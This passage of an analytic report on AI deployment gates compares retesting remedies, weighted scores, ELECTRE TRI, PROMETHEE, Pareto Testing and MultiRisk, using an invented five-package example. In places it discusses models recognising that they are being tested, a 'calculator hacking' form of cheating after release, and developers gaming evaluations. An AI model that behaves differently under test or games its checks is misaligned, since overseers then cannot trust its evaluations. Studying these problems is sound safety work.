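A cap on perplexity would therefore give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A similar shift towards what wasn't measured happened with diesel cars, though here nobody would have to cheat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity still improve about 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, and might slow it by less if they redirected their effort.

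Companies could also game a limit deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could meet a perplexity limit despite its capability. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and would accept it as one measure among several. Kaplan also wants several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures seems right, but it brings back the problem of setting their limits together.

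### Remedies

Retesting has the simplest remedies. A developer can cap the number of attempts or pool the results from every attempt. If it pools three tests of D, for a total of 3,000 trials per criterion, D passes about 23 percent of the time instead of 70. E passes about 25 percent of the time, so the better package now has a slight advantage.

The gate can also require stronger evidence on each retry. Suppose the first test uses a 2.5 percent significance level and each retry halves it. The levels add up to less than 5 percent however many retries there are, so a release that breaks a limit never has more than a 5 percent chance of passing. With 1,000 misuse attempts per test and a limit of 2 percent, the gate can accept at most 11 successful attempts on the first test, 10 on the second and 9 on the third. D's chance of passing within three tests falls to about 1 percent. The drawbacks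 are that good models are also less likely to pass and that the developer has to report every test honestly.

Fixing the tests in advance deals with weak tests and selective reporting. Before the first trial, the developer would register the package, the test requests, the scoring rules and the sample size with someone outside the launch team. If the tests could never change, they could become out of date, because attackers keep inventing methods. The rules could let the developer add harder tests later but not drop any or dilute them with easy ones.

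For a package chosen from many candidates, the remedy is a held-out test, one that played no part in building or choosing the package. In the example with ten variants of D, at least one is almost certain to pass the first round. The winner would then have only about a 33 percent chance of passing a held-out test, or far less under the stricter gate. But each time the developer sees a result and adjusts the model, the test becomes a little more like training data, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

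Outside assessors help when a developer has chosen tests that make its model look good. SecureBio found a larger rise in wrongful refusals for Astra than OpenAI did, and outsiders with portable instruments exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Assessors need to be free to choose their own tests and publish the results. A model may still recognise an independent assessor's test, and AISI could not determine whether the newer Claude models did so.

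More realistic tests may help with that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between users and an older OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Because the requests are real, they contain few signs of a test, and the new model suspected it was being tested about as often as it did in actual use. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. In the categories where the team could compare it with tests built from difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time and those tests were right 54 percent of the time.

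The predicted rates were less precise. Most were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate overall. The largest error was for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2. The main cause of this error was that the simulation did not reproduce the model's tools faithfully. If errors like these are normal, package E's margin of a tenth of a percentage point gives no protection.

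A larger safety margin would help with E and with tuning to the limit in general. If the gate requires an observed misuse rate of at most 1.5 percent to protect a limit of 2 percent, a developer that tunes to 1.5 still leaves some room for error. But a margin applies only to what the test measures. Halving the laboratory limit on nitrogen oxides would not have reduced Volkswagen's emissions on the road as long as its cars could still meet the limit in the laboratory. Similarly, a stricter refusal limit does not help the chemistry teachers if nobody counts their requests.

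Monitoring after release is the best chance of finding harm that the tests missed. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from its use, then applied the same measurements to both, which is how they discovered the calculator problem. A developer could publish such forecasts before every release and commit to restricting the model if the real rates exceed its limits. It would also need to check other evidence, such as complaints from people whose requests the model refuses. Monitoring can't undo harm, and it's of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model where the developer can't see it.

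## Weighted scores, vetoes and outranking

A developer that would rather release package D than package E needs a rule that lets low leakage and few wrongful refusals make up for a misuse rate slightly over the limit. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum. The developer multiplies each risk by a weight and adds the results,

S(x) = w_1·r_1(x) + w_2·r_2(x) + … + w_m·r_m(x),

then releases the package with the lowest total, or any package whose total is low enough.

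In a weighted sum, w_1/w_2 is the number of points by which risk 2 must fall to offset a one-point rise in risk 1. The weights therefore set a rate of exchange between the risks, though people often read them as measures of importance. The rate depends on the units, so a developer that switches from measuring leakage per hundred attacks to measuring it per thousand must cut the weight on leakage to a tenth to keep the same trade-off.

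One way to remove the units is to divide each risk by its limit and add the ratios with equal weights:

| Package | Misuse ÷ 2 | Leakage ÷ 3 | Refusal ÷ 5 | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 2.37 |
| A | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.53 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.75 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.90 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 3.12 |

D comes first, as the developer hoped. But A beats E, although A's misuse rate is twice the limit. Under these weights, one point of misuse adds as much to the total as 1.5 points of leakage or 2.5 points of wrongful refusals. A's misuse rate is 2.1 points higher than E's, which adds 1.05 to its total, but its lower leakage and wrongful refusal rates subtract 1.41. If a successful misuse could lead to a serious attack, few people would accept this trade-off once it was spelled out.

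The limits set the exchange rates between criteria here, so equal weights are not neutral. Halving the misuse limit would double the weight on misuse, even if the developer tightened the limit for an unrelated reason. A compensatory score also gives the developer a reason to improve whichever criterion is easiest to improve and let another get worse. Cutting wrongful refusals by 2.5 points would offset one more point of misuse.

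### No weights make E the best package

Suppose the developer changes the weight on misuse but keeps the weights on leakage and refusals. A has the lowest total when the misuse weight is below about 0.81 times its original value, D when it is between 0.81 and 2.10 times, and B when it is higher, so E doesn't have the lowest total at any misuse weight.

Changing the other weights doesn't help. Take the average of B and D on each criterion:

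((1.5 + 2.2)/2, (3.6 + 2.0)/2, (4.0 + 3.0)/2) = (1.85, 2.8, 3.5).

E's risks are (1.9, 2.9, 4.9), which are higher than the average point's on every criterion. So the average point has a lower total than E under any weights that are non-negative and not all zero. Because the sum is linear, the average point's total is the average of B's and D's totals. Those two totals can't both be above their average, so at least one of them is lower than E's. The proof uses the average point only for comparison, so it holds even if the developer can't mix the two packages in deployment.

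E is the only package that meets all three limits, yet no weighted sum ranks it first. A developer that already doubted E may welcome this, but one that had good reasons for its limits should be worried, because a weighted sum penalizes a rise in misuse from 1.9 to 2.1 percent exactly as much as a rise from 0.9 to 1.1 percent.

The developer can change that by using a curved scale, so that each further point of risk adds more to the score than the last, but the curve has to be steep. If the developer raises each ratio in the table to a whole-number power before adding, D still wins at the eighth power and E first wins at the ninth. At the ninth power, a ratio of 1.2 contributes more than five times as much as a ratio of 1, so the score is close to a conjunctive rule.

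Some real models may be in E's position. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, applied up to 100 million random sets of weights to published results for 21 language models on six measures, including safety, privacy and robustness. Eleven of the models had no rival that was better on every measure, but only five of those ever came first. In a second collection of eight models, seven had no such rival and four ever came first. Steinle expects the others to come first if the sampling goes on long enough. Some may, but a model like E can't, because no set of weights favours it.

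Steinle proposes using a model's share of these wins as its trustworthiness score, which spares the developer from choosing exact weights. In the invented example, if the developer drew the weights on the three ratios uniformly at random, A would win about 49 percent of the time and B and D about 25 percent each. A would therefore score as the most trustworthy package despite having double the permitted misuse rate, so averaging over many opinions about weights can't replace a veto.

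### When a weighted score preserves a veto

A developer may hope to get the effect of a veto by giving a criterion a large weight or by setting a demanding pass mark. Whether this works is a matter of arithmetic. Let each criterion have a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), let the weights sum to 1, and let a release pass if its weighted total is at least T. A release that scores 0 on criterion i can reach at most 1 − w_i, by getting full marks on everything else. A zero on criterion i therefore always blocks release only if

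1 − w_i < T, or equivalently w_i > 1 − T.

Every criterion has a veto only if the smallest weight exceeds 1 − T, where T is the pass mark. With m criteria, the smallest weight can't be more than 1/m, so T must be above 1 − 1/m, which is about 0.67 for three criteria and 0.9 for ten.

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the same condition for weights that need not sum to 1. An earlier draft claimed that a score of this kind could always let a vetoed case through. A reviewer refuted this with an example in which three unweighted scores are added and the pass mark is 2.5. If one score is zero, the other two can add up to at most 2, so the case fails. *Right-to-Act* (2026) similarly overstates its result when it claims that no choice of weights can guarantee a veto unless the score becomes an explicit hard constraint. Its proof assumes that the other criteria can reach the pass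 mark by themselves, which they cannot do if the pass mark is high enough.

The overstatement is close to the truth in practice, though, because the condition protects only against a score of exactly zero. The lowest score on criterion i that can still pass is

1 − (1 − T)/w_i.

With ten equal weights and a pass mark of 0.91, a release can pass with a score of 0.1 on one criterion if it scores 1 on the other nine. Raising the pass mark to 0.95 ensures that every passing release scores at least 0.5 on each criterion, but a release that scores 0.94 on everything then fails. Strong vetoes on many criteria leave almost no room for high scores to compensate for low ones, which was the reason for using a weighted score.

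A published score for medical AI shows that the condition is easy to miss. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) uses a formula to rate the security of models that predict patients' outcomes. Resistance to three kinds of attack has weights of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, and calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, has a weight of 0.20. A model needs 80 points out of 100 to earn the top verdict, "production". A model with a zero on calibration and full marks elsewhere scores exactly 80, so it passes. The formula gives a zero on calibration to any model whose predicted probabilities are off by more than about 8 percentage points on average. One of the intensive-care models in the study was off by 33.5 points, but it failed only because it also did badly on other criteria. A zero on the heaviest criterion always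 prevents the top verdict, because it leaves at most 65 points.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them allows less compensation between them. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a release score for AI agents that is a weighted geometric mean of four scores out of 100. With equal weights, if three scores are 100 and the fourth is 10, the ordinary average is 77.5 and the geometric mean is 56. The paper calls compensation under this formula "limited, not eliminated", and adds a second stage in which release-blocking rules cap the final score however high the mean is.

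### ELECTRE TRI

Outranking methods replace exchange rates between criteria with something closer to a vote. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on a sufficiently important set of criteria and not unacceptably worse on any. Bernard Roy introduced the ELECTRE family of these methods in the 1960s. ELECTRE TRI, introduced in 1992, sorts options into categories by comparing each one with a fixed reference. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2021), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, describe a version with the two categories a deployment gate needs, acceptable and unacceptable.

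For the invented example, the reference profile is the list of limits, (2, 3, 5). Suppose the developer gives misuse a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.3 each, and sets three tolerances at 10, 20 and 50 percent of each limit:

| Criterion | Weight | Limit | Full support up to | No support from | Veto from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse success | 0.4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Privacy leakage | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
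| Wrongful refusal | 0.3 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The smallest tolerance is the indifference threshold, q_i, within which the developer treats a package as no worse than the limit. The next is the preference threshold, p_i, at which the package is clearly worse. The largest is the veto threshold, v_i. The calculation then runs as follows, with the formulas turned round because lower risks are better here:

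1. For each criterion, find how far it supports the claim that the package is at least as good as the profile. This support, c_i, is 1 up to t_i + q_i and 0 from t_i + p_i. In between it is (t_i + p_i − r_i)/(p_i − q_i).
2. Add up the weighted support, C = Σ w_i·c_i. This is the concordance.
3. For each criterion, find how strongly it opposes the claim. This discordance, d_i, is 0 up to t_i + p_i and 1 from t_i + v_i. In between it is (r_i − t_i − p_i)/(v_i − p_i).
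4. Compute the credibility of the claim. Start with C, and for every criterion whose d_i is greater than C, multiply by (1 − d_i)/(1 − C). A full veto makes the credibility zero.
5. Accept the package if its credibility is at least the cutting level, a number between 0.5 and 1 that the developer has chosen.

| Package | Support on misuse | Support on leakage | Support on refusal | Concordance | Credibility |
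|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 (veto on misuse) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cutting level of 0.75 accepts D and E, and a level of 0.65 also accepts B and C. The lower level means roughly that a package may clearly miss the leakage limit or the refusal limit, but not both, and may never clearly miss the misuse limit. People can debate the policy more easily in this form than as the number 0.65.

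The veto takes effect gradually. If B's leakage rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, its credibility would stay at 0.7, because discordance would still be below concordance. At 4.3 percent its credibility would fall to 0.52, and at 4.5 percent to zero. A would fail at either cutting level even without a veto, since its concordance is only 0.6. But the veto would matter for A if the developer lowered the cutting level to 0.55.

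Under this method, good results on one measure can offset bad results on another only up to a fixed limit. Support is capped at 1, so A's leakage of 1 percent counts for no more than 3.3 percent would, and no improvement in leakage or refusals can make up for A's misuse rate. With a cutting level of 0.75, even a package with perfect results elsewhere fails once its misuse rate passes about 2.33 percent.

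The drawback is a softer limit. D passes because the developer has declared a misuse rate of 2.2 percent to be as good as 2 percent. At a cutting level of 1, the method is a conjunctive rule with limits of 2.2, 3.3 and 5.5. The thresholds exist partly to allow for imprecise measurements, but a package that measures 2.2 may really be at 2.6, and uncertainty about a danger is normally a reason for a stricter limit. The developer could lower the misuse profile to 1.8 and keep the same tolerances in points, so that full support ends at 2. D's credibility would then drop to 0.6, and a cutting level of 0.65 would reject it while still accepting B and C.

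A safety gate should use the procedure above, the cautious version that researchers call pessimistic, which accepts a package only if it outranks the profile. The optimistic version rejects a package only if the profile outranks it and it does not outrank the profile. With the same tolerances, the optimistic version would accept A, which has a misuse rate of 4 percent. The profile's leakage is 2 points higher than A's, which is enough for a veto against the profile, so neither outranks the other.

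Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019), in *ELECTRE-Score*, recommend ELECTRE methods when criteria have very different scales, data are imprecise, and a strong score on one criterion should not offset every weakness on another (unlimited compensation). All three conditions apply to AI safety tests. They concede that methods built on value functions (the weighted sum is the simplest) work better when every criterion is a number, the data are exact and the decision-maker accepts compensation throughout. They also concede that ELECTRE comparisons can form cycles, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, and that the result for two options can depend on a third. ELECTRE TRI avoids most of these problems because it compares each package only with the profile.

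It also sorts options without ranking them. D and E both have a credibility of 1, so the developer still needs another reason to choose between them.

### Ranking packages against one another with PROMETHEE

PROMETHEE II, another widely used outranking method, ranks the options by comparing every pair. For each criterion the developer chooses a preference function P_i, which turns the difference between two packages into a number from 0 to 1. The weighted preference for x over y is

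π(x, y) = Σ w_i·P_i(r_i(y) − r_i(x)),

and the score of x, its net flow, is the average of π(x, y) − π(y, x) over all the other packages y. The highest net flow wins. Keep the weights at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and change only the preference functions:

| How the developer counts a difference between two packages | Winner | Its net flow |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference counts in full | A | 0.20 |
| In proportion to its size, reaching 1 at 2, 3 and 5 points | D | 0.14 |
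| In full, but only from 2, 2.5 and 5 points | E | 0.10 |

The last row ignores nearly every difference in the example, so few developers would choose it in good faith, but one that had already decided on E might. Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, report that on an existing dataset they could put any option first by changing the preference functions but not the weights. They present this as a best case for each option and suggest limiting how far the functions may change. Anyone who checks a PROMETHEE ranking by varying only the weights would miss its sensitivity to the preference functions.

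The ranking also depends on which packages are on the list. When any difference counts in full, B and D tie. If the developer withdraws E, D moves ahead of B, although neither package has changed. Arrow's theorem on combining rankings concerns this kind of dependence. PROMETHEE is better suited to choosing among acceptable packages than to deciding whether any of them is acceptable, because it compares packages with each other rather than with a fixed standard, and some package always comes first.

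### Where the parameters come from

With three criteria, the conjunctive rule needs three numbers and ELECTRE TRI needs 16: three limits, three weights, nine thresholds and a cutting level. With ten criteria, ELECTRE TRI needs 51. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) argues that asking decision-makers for these numbers directly is bad practice, because people tend to give arbitrary answers when they don't know how the model will use them. For example, a weight of 0.4 is an exchange rate in a weighted sum but a share of the vote in ELECTRE TRI. Someone who says that misuse is "twice as important" as refusals may not mean either.

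The usual remedy for weighted sums is the swing method. The developer asks a panel to imagine a package with the worst value in the table on every criterion, and to say which criterion they would improve first. Suppose they choose to cut misuse from 4.0 to 1.5 percent and give that change 100 points, then give 40 points to cutting wrongful refusals from 6.0 to 1.0 percent. Each percentage point of misuse is then worth 100/2.5 = 40 points and each percentage point of refusals 40/5 = 8, so one percentage point of misuse offsets five of refusals. These weights depend on the ranges in the table, so if a new package with 11 percent refusals doubled the refusal range, the developer would have to ask the panel again.

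*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) describes individual interviews with 11 stakeholders using the swing method. The interviewers also asked whether hypothetical options were equally good overall, to test whether the stakeholders accepted compensation between objectives at all. A deployment panel could sensibly be asked the same thing, because someone who thinks no number of polite refusals could offset one serious attack can't give a rate for trading one against the other. The interviewers shortened some of the other questions to save time, and the paper recommends a thorough sensitivity analysis when interviewers do this.

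How a developer divides the criteria might also affect their weights. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists a 1988 experiment that tested how splitting an objective changes the weight people give it, using 256 business students who evaluated a future job. If splitting raises the weight, replacing one privacy criterion with four could make privacy count for more without anyone deciding that it should.

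For sorting methods, Ersek Uyanık favours questions about whole cases, such as "would you release this package?" Even the simplest form of the problem, working out which combinations of satisfied criteria are enough, has 168 possible answers for four criteria and about 2.4 trillion for seven. A good question can rule out many of these answers at once, but a busy panel won't sit through hundreds of questions. Analysts therefore often collect a few example decisions and look for parameters that reproduce them.

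Usually, many sets of parameters reproduce a panel's decisions. Suppose a panel would release D and E and reject A, B and C. With the weights and tolerances above, every cutting level above 0.7 reproduces those five decisions. But a sixth package with a misuse rate of 2.3 percent and low rates on the other two criteria has a credibility of 0.8, so it passes at a level of 0.75 and fails at 0.85. The panel's five decisions aren't enough to choose between those levels. Robust methods identify the decisions that are the same under every set of parameters that fits the panel's examples. A cautious gate would release a package only if it passed under all of those sets, and return the rest to the panel.

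Rankings can change with the weights even when everyone understands them. In one of Steinle's collections, which scores models on eight measures, GPT-4 comes first with 71.9 points if three robustness measures get 20 percent of the weight each and the other five get 8 percent each. If avoiding toxic language gets 30 percent and the other seven measures get 10 percent each, GPT-4 falls to third with 63.6, and Llama 2 leads with 75.8. Both sets of weights are easy to defend, so a developer that publishes only the winning total leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

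### Vetoes first, then a comparison

The weighted sum goes wrong when A's low refusal rate offsets a misuse rate that nobody would tolerate. It is much more reasonable for choosing among packages that are all tolerable. Besanson likewise rejects weighted scores for requirements that must each have a veto, but accepts them for choosing among options that meet those requirements. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes judging uses of AI in a similar order, first excluding any use that fails a minimum standard of rights and then comparing the rest on several criteria. Ahn's proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment.

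In the invented example, the developer can't screen with its ordinary limits because only E would pass, leaving nothing to compare. It needs looser but firmer limits for the vetoes. With a firm misuse limit of 2.5 percent, the screen removes A, and the equal-weight score then selects D. Lowering that limit to 2.1 percent also removes D, and the score selects B, which has a leakage rate of 3.6 percent. If the developer adds a firm leakage limit of 3.5 percent, B is removed and E is selected. The weights are the same throughout, so the choice between B, D and E depends entirely on where the developer sets the veto limits.

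A test on real software gave a similar result. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) graded 30 publicly available AI agents on a scale from 0 to 7. A weighted score of up to 40 capabilities sets a provisional level, and gates with minimum requirements can hold the final level below it. In 2,000 trials, the team randomly varied the weights and other scoring settings. The provisional level changed for a median of 9 agents, but the final level never changed for more than one. When the team also varied the gate thresholds, the final level changed for a median of 10 agents. Relaxing the safety gate by one point on its four-point scale changed the final level for 13 agents.

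Naik and colleagues set those thresholds by their own judgement. They also examined only code and documentation and did not run the agents, which under their rules capped every final level at 2. The gates may matter less when there is enough evidence to reach the higher levels. Still, choosing the cutoffs probably deserves more of a developer's time than negotiating the weights.

Screening first limits how bad the worst outcome can be, and outsiders can check why an option was rejected, as they can with the conjunctive rule. Among the options that pass, strength on one criterion can still compensate for weakness on another, so D doesn't have to lose to E over two-tenths of a point. However, the comparison always produces a winner, even when all the remaining options are poor. The developer therefore has to set the vetoes at levels it could accept on several criteria at once, or require a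 minimum total score.

The main objection is that a hard cutoff treats nearly equal releases very differently. A firm limit of 2.5 percent excludes a package at 2.51 percent but allows one at 2.49, even if the excluded package leaks half as much data. The two differ by two successful misuses in 10,000 attempts. In the agent study, nine of the agents that the safety gate held at level 1 were there because of a single low rating each, and the judges agreed on one safety requirement only slightly more often than chance.

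This is a drawback, but a developer can't avoid it by choosing another method. ELECTRE TRI reduces support gradually between 2.2 and 2.4 percent, but it then compares the credibility with a cutting level. A weighted score also has a cutoff, its pass mark. Any rule that ends in release or no release must treat some pair of nearly equal packages differently, so the developer can only choose where the cutoff falls.

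A larger test can settle some close cases, though distinguishing a rate of 2.49 percent from one of 2.51 percent would take millions of attempts. For a risk serious enough to have a veto, a result that is still unclear after the larger test should count as a failure, even though this will sometimes exclude the better package.

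## Choosing among trade-offs with Pareto methods

A developer with many candidate packages can discard some of them without setting any weights or limits. Package x dominates package y if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one:

r_i(x) ≤ r_i(y) for every i, and r_i(x) < r_i(y) for at least one i.

In the invented example, E dominates C because the two have the same misuse and leakage rates but E wrongly refuses fewer requests. This is the only case of dominance, so A, B, D and E form the Pareto front, the set of packages that no other package dominates. A developer has no reason to release C while E is available, however it weighs misuse, leakage and refusals.

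The front also makes it easy to see what each improvement costs:

| Move | Misuse avoided (points) | Leakage added per point avoided | Refusals added per point avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| D to B | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| D to E | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

A developer that wants less misuse than D allows gives up much less per point of reduction by moving to B than by moving to E. The reason to choose E over B is that B exceeds the leakage limit.

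A package can be on the Pareto front and still be unacceptable. Package A is on the front, but its misuse rate is twice the permitted limit. A model that refused every request would also be on the front, because no useful model is likely to match its misuse and leakage rates of zero. Whether a package is on the front also depends on which other packages the developer has built. If the developer withdrew E, C would join the front without having improved.

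Measurement error makes the Pareto front even less certain. Suppose the developer tests C and E on 1,000 separate requests for each criterion. To dominate C, E has to score at least as well on all three criteria, but their true rates are equal on two, so any difference in those scores is due to chance. By a normal approximation, E would appear to dominate C only about a quarter of the time.

### Why most packages survive when there are many criteria

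The front removed one package in five with three criteria, but it would probably remove none with ten. If the criteria are independent and there are no ties, the probability that a given package beats another on every criterion is 1/8 with three criteria and 1/1,024 with ten.

The expected size of the front follows from a short argument. Sort n packages from best to worst on one criterion. Only the packages ahead of the k-th one can dominate it, and they do so only if one of them also beats it on the other m − 1 criteria. By symmetry, the k-th package avoids this with probability N(k, m − 1)/k, where N(k, m − 1) is the expected size of a front with k packages and m − 1 criteria. So

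N(n, m) = N(1, m − 1)/1 + N(2, m − 1)/2 + … + N(n, m − 1)/n,

starting from N(n, 1) = 1. For 100 packages, this gives:

| Criteria | Expected packages on the front, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

Real criteria are not independent. The Pareto front is smaller when they tend to improve together and larger when they conflict, as reducing misuse and reducing refusals often do. A developer with ten criteria therefore needs to group some of them before looking for the front, or accept that the front will rule out very few options.

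### Pareto Testing

A developer that checks hundreds of candidates against its limits will find some that pass by luck. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) address this in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* by using some of the data to find the Pareto front and the rest to test the candidates on it.

Their method extends Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021 for choosing the settings of a trained model. For each candidate setting, the developer tests the hypothesis that at least one risk is above its limit, and certifies the setting if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence by bounding the probability of a result at least this good if the risk were above its limit. With several limits, the developer uses the largest p-value, by the same reasoning as Berger's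 intersection-union test.

Testing more settings makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so Learn then Test includes a correction. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the settings. With a permitted error of 10 percent and 6,480 settings, each setting would need a p-value below about 0.000015 to pass, and many good settings would fail.

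Pareto Testing avoids most of this cost by testing only promising candidates, in a sensible order:

1. Split the test data at random into two parts.
2. On one part, measure the packages on every criterion and keep those on the front. The criteria can include some without limits, such as running cost.
3. Still on that part, calculate each package's p-value for each limit and take the worst. Order the packages from the smallest worst p-value to the largest.
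4. On the other part, recalculate the worst p-values in that order. Certify each package whose value is below the permitted error δ, and stop at the first failure.
5. Among the certified packages, choose the best on the criteria without limits.

When there are too many criteria, the developer can also shrink the front after step 3 by grouping all the criteria that have limits into a single criterion, the worst p-value.

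The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified package meets every limit. The first package in the order that breaks a limit passes its test with probability at most δ. If it fails, testing stops and no later package is certified. The procedure can therefore certify an unsafe package only if that first one passes, so it needs no further correction however long the list is.

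The proof requires the developer to fix the order before looking at the second part of the data. If ten packages each sit exactly at a limit and are tested at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 40 percent, the same as for one such package tested ten times. With a fixed order, the chance of certifying any of them is at most 5 percent, because the developer stops when the first package fails. If the developer chose the order after seeing all the results, it could put the lucky package first, and the chance would return to 40 percent.

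In the invented example, suppose the first part has 1,000 trials per criterion and the measured rates happen to equal the true ones. The worst p-values are then about 0.48 for E, 0.72 for D, 0.88 for B and almost 1 for A, so the developer tests E first. If the second part is large enough for E to pass, D will almost certainly fail next and the developer will release E. If E fails, the developer will certify nothing. Pareto Testing applies limits carefully to many candidates, but it can't help a developer that doubts whether its limits pick the right package.

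The original experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried to make BERT, a language model from 2018, run faster on five text-classification tasks without losing much accuracy. They could remove parts of the input, skip later layers, or remove some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, which gave 6,480 combinations. Methods that picked the best-looking combination without a correction broke the accuracy limit more often than the permitted 10 percent. Pareto Testing stayed within the permitted rate and used the least computation of the methods that had a guarantee. A search algorithm that tried as few as 50 combinations also gave reasonable results, which matters for safety packages because testing each one takes a lot of resources.

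Researchers have since applied the underlying method to current systems. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) uses Learn then Test to choose faster ways of running a language model while limiting how often the faster version gets a question wrong that the original gets right. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) comes closer to a deployment gate, certifying the written instructions for a language model that screens for threats such as leaks of sensitive information.

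### MultiRisk and budgets for a chain of filters

Learn then Test works for any set of limits, but its correction for settings that pass by luck can also reject settings that meet the limits. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the correction in the special case of a model with several output filters in a fixed order of priority.

Each filter j gives an answer a score S_j, such as an estimate of how dangerous it is, and has a threshold λ_j. The service checks the filters in order. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold decides what happens, which might be a refusal, a warning or a fresh attempt. If no score exceeds its threshold, the user gets the original answer. The intervention for filter j has a cost V_j, such as the inconvenience of a refusal, and the developer sets a budget β_j for its average:

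average of V_j × [filters 1 to j − 1 let the answer through and filter j stops it] ≤ β_j.

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The developer wants to minimise the cost of the answers that reach users unchanged while staying within these budgets.

Lowering a threshold stops more answers and uses more of that filter's budget. The developer can therefore choose the thresholds one at a time instead of searching all the combinations, setting λ_1 as low as its budget allows, then λ_2 as low as its own budget allows given λ_1, and so on.

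The simple version of the algorithm compares each budget with the average cost in a calibration set, a sample of past requests. The full version also allows for the next request, by assuming that it will have the highest possible cost. For the first filter, the condition is

(total cost in the calibration set + highest possible cost) / (n + 1) ≤ β_1,

where n is the number of calibration requests. If every refusal costs 1, the budget is 5 percent and n is 500, the simple version allows 25 refusals in the calibration set and the full version allows 24. For later filters, the full version also allows for error in the earlier thresholds.

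The difference is tiny there but can be large when rare events have very high costs. In a simulation with only 20 calibration requests, one filter had a cost budget of 0.23 and a 1 percent chance of incurring a cost of 90. The simple version's average cost was 0.67, almost three times the budget. The full version intervened so rarely that its cost was zero.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to questions from a safety dataset, with 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged results over ten random splits. The first filter scored content about violent crime, weapons and self-harm, the second scored non-violent crime, defamation and privacy violations, and the third scored the model's uncertainty about its own wording. Each filter intervened by replacing the answer with a refusal. Joshi and colleagues varied one budget at a time from 10 to 50 percent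 of the highest loss. Both versions of MultiRisk kept the three losses close to their budgets and had a lower loss for unchanged answers than three versions of Learn then Test.

Some of MultiRisk's advantage over Learn then Test probably comes from how Joshi and colleagues adjusted for Learn then Test's stronger guarantee. Learn then Test limits the chance that the chosen thresholds exceed any budget. MultiRisk limits the average cost over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give thresholds that exceed a budget. To compare the two, they gave Learn then Test smaller budgets, assuming that its failures would incur the highest possible cost. At a 5 percent error level, for example, this would reduce a budget of 10 percent of the highest possible cost to about 5.3 percent.

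Pareto Testing would not have helped in this setting. Tightening a filter always improves one objective and worsens another, so every combination of thresholds is on the Pareto front, and finding the front would not eliminate any of them.

The more serious limitation for a deployment gate is that MultiRisk's budgets cap only the losses from intervening. In the experiment, this meant the helpfulness lost through refusals, and even an unchanged answer was scored by how unhelpful it was. No budget limited the harm from dangerous answers that got past the filters. The budgets are therefore much more like the invented example's limit on wrongful refusals than its limit on misuse.

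The two kinds of limit can even be incompatible. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers would be harmful, and a filter's budget allows it to refuse 5 percent of requests. Even a perfect filter would let through half of the harmful answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general condition. If a share μ of answers is bad and the developer wants at most α among those it releases, it must withhold at least

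(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all answers. With μ at 10 percent and α at 2 percent, that is 8.2 percent, so the 5 percent budget would make the harm limit impossible to meet. A developer can check this before it tunes any filter.

### Mixing packages that fail alone

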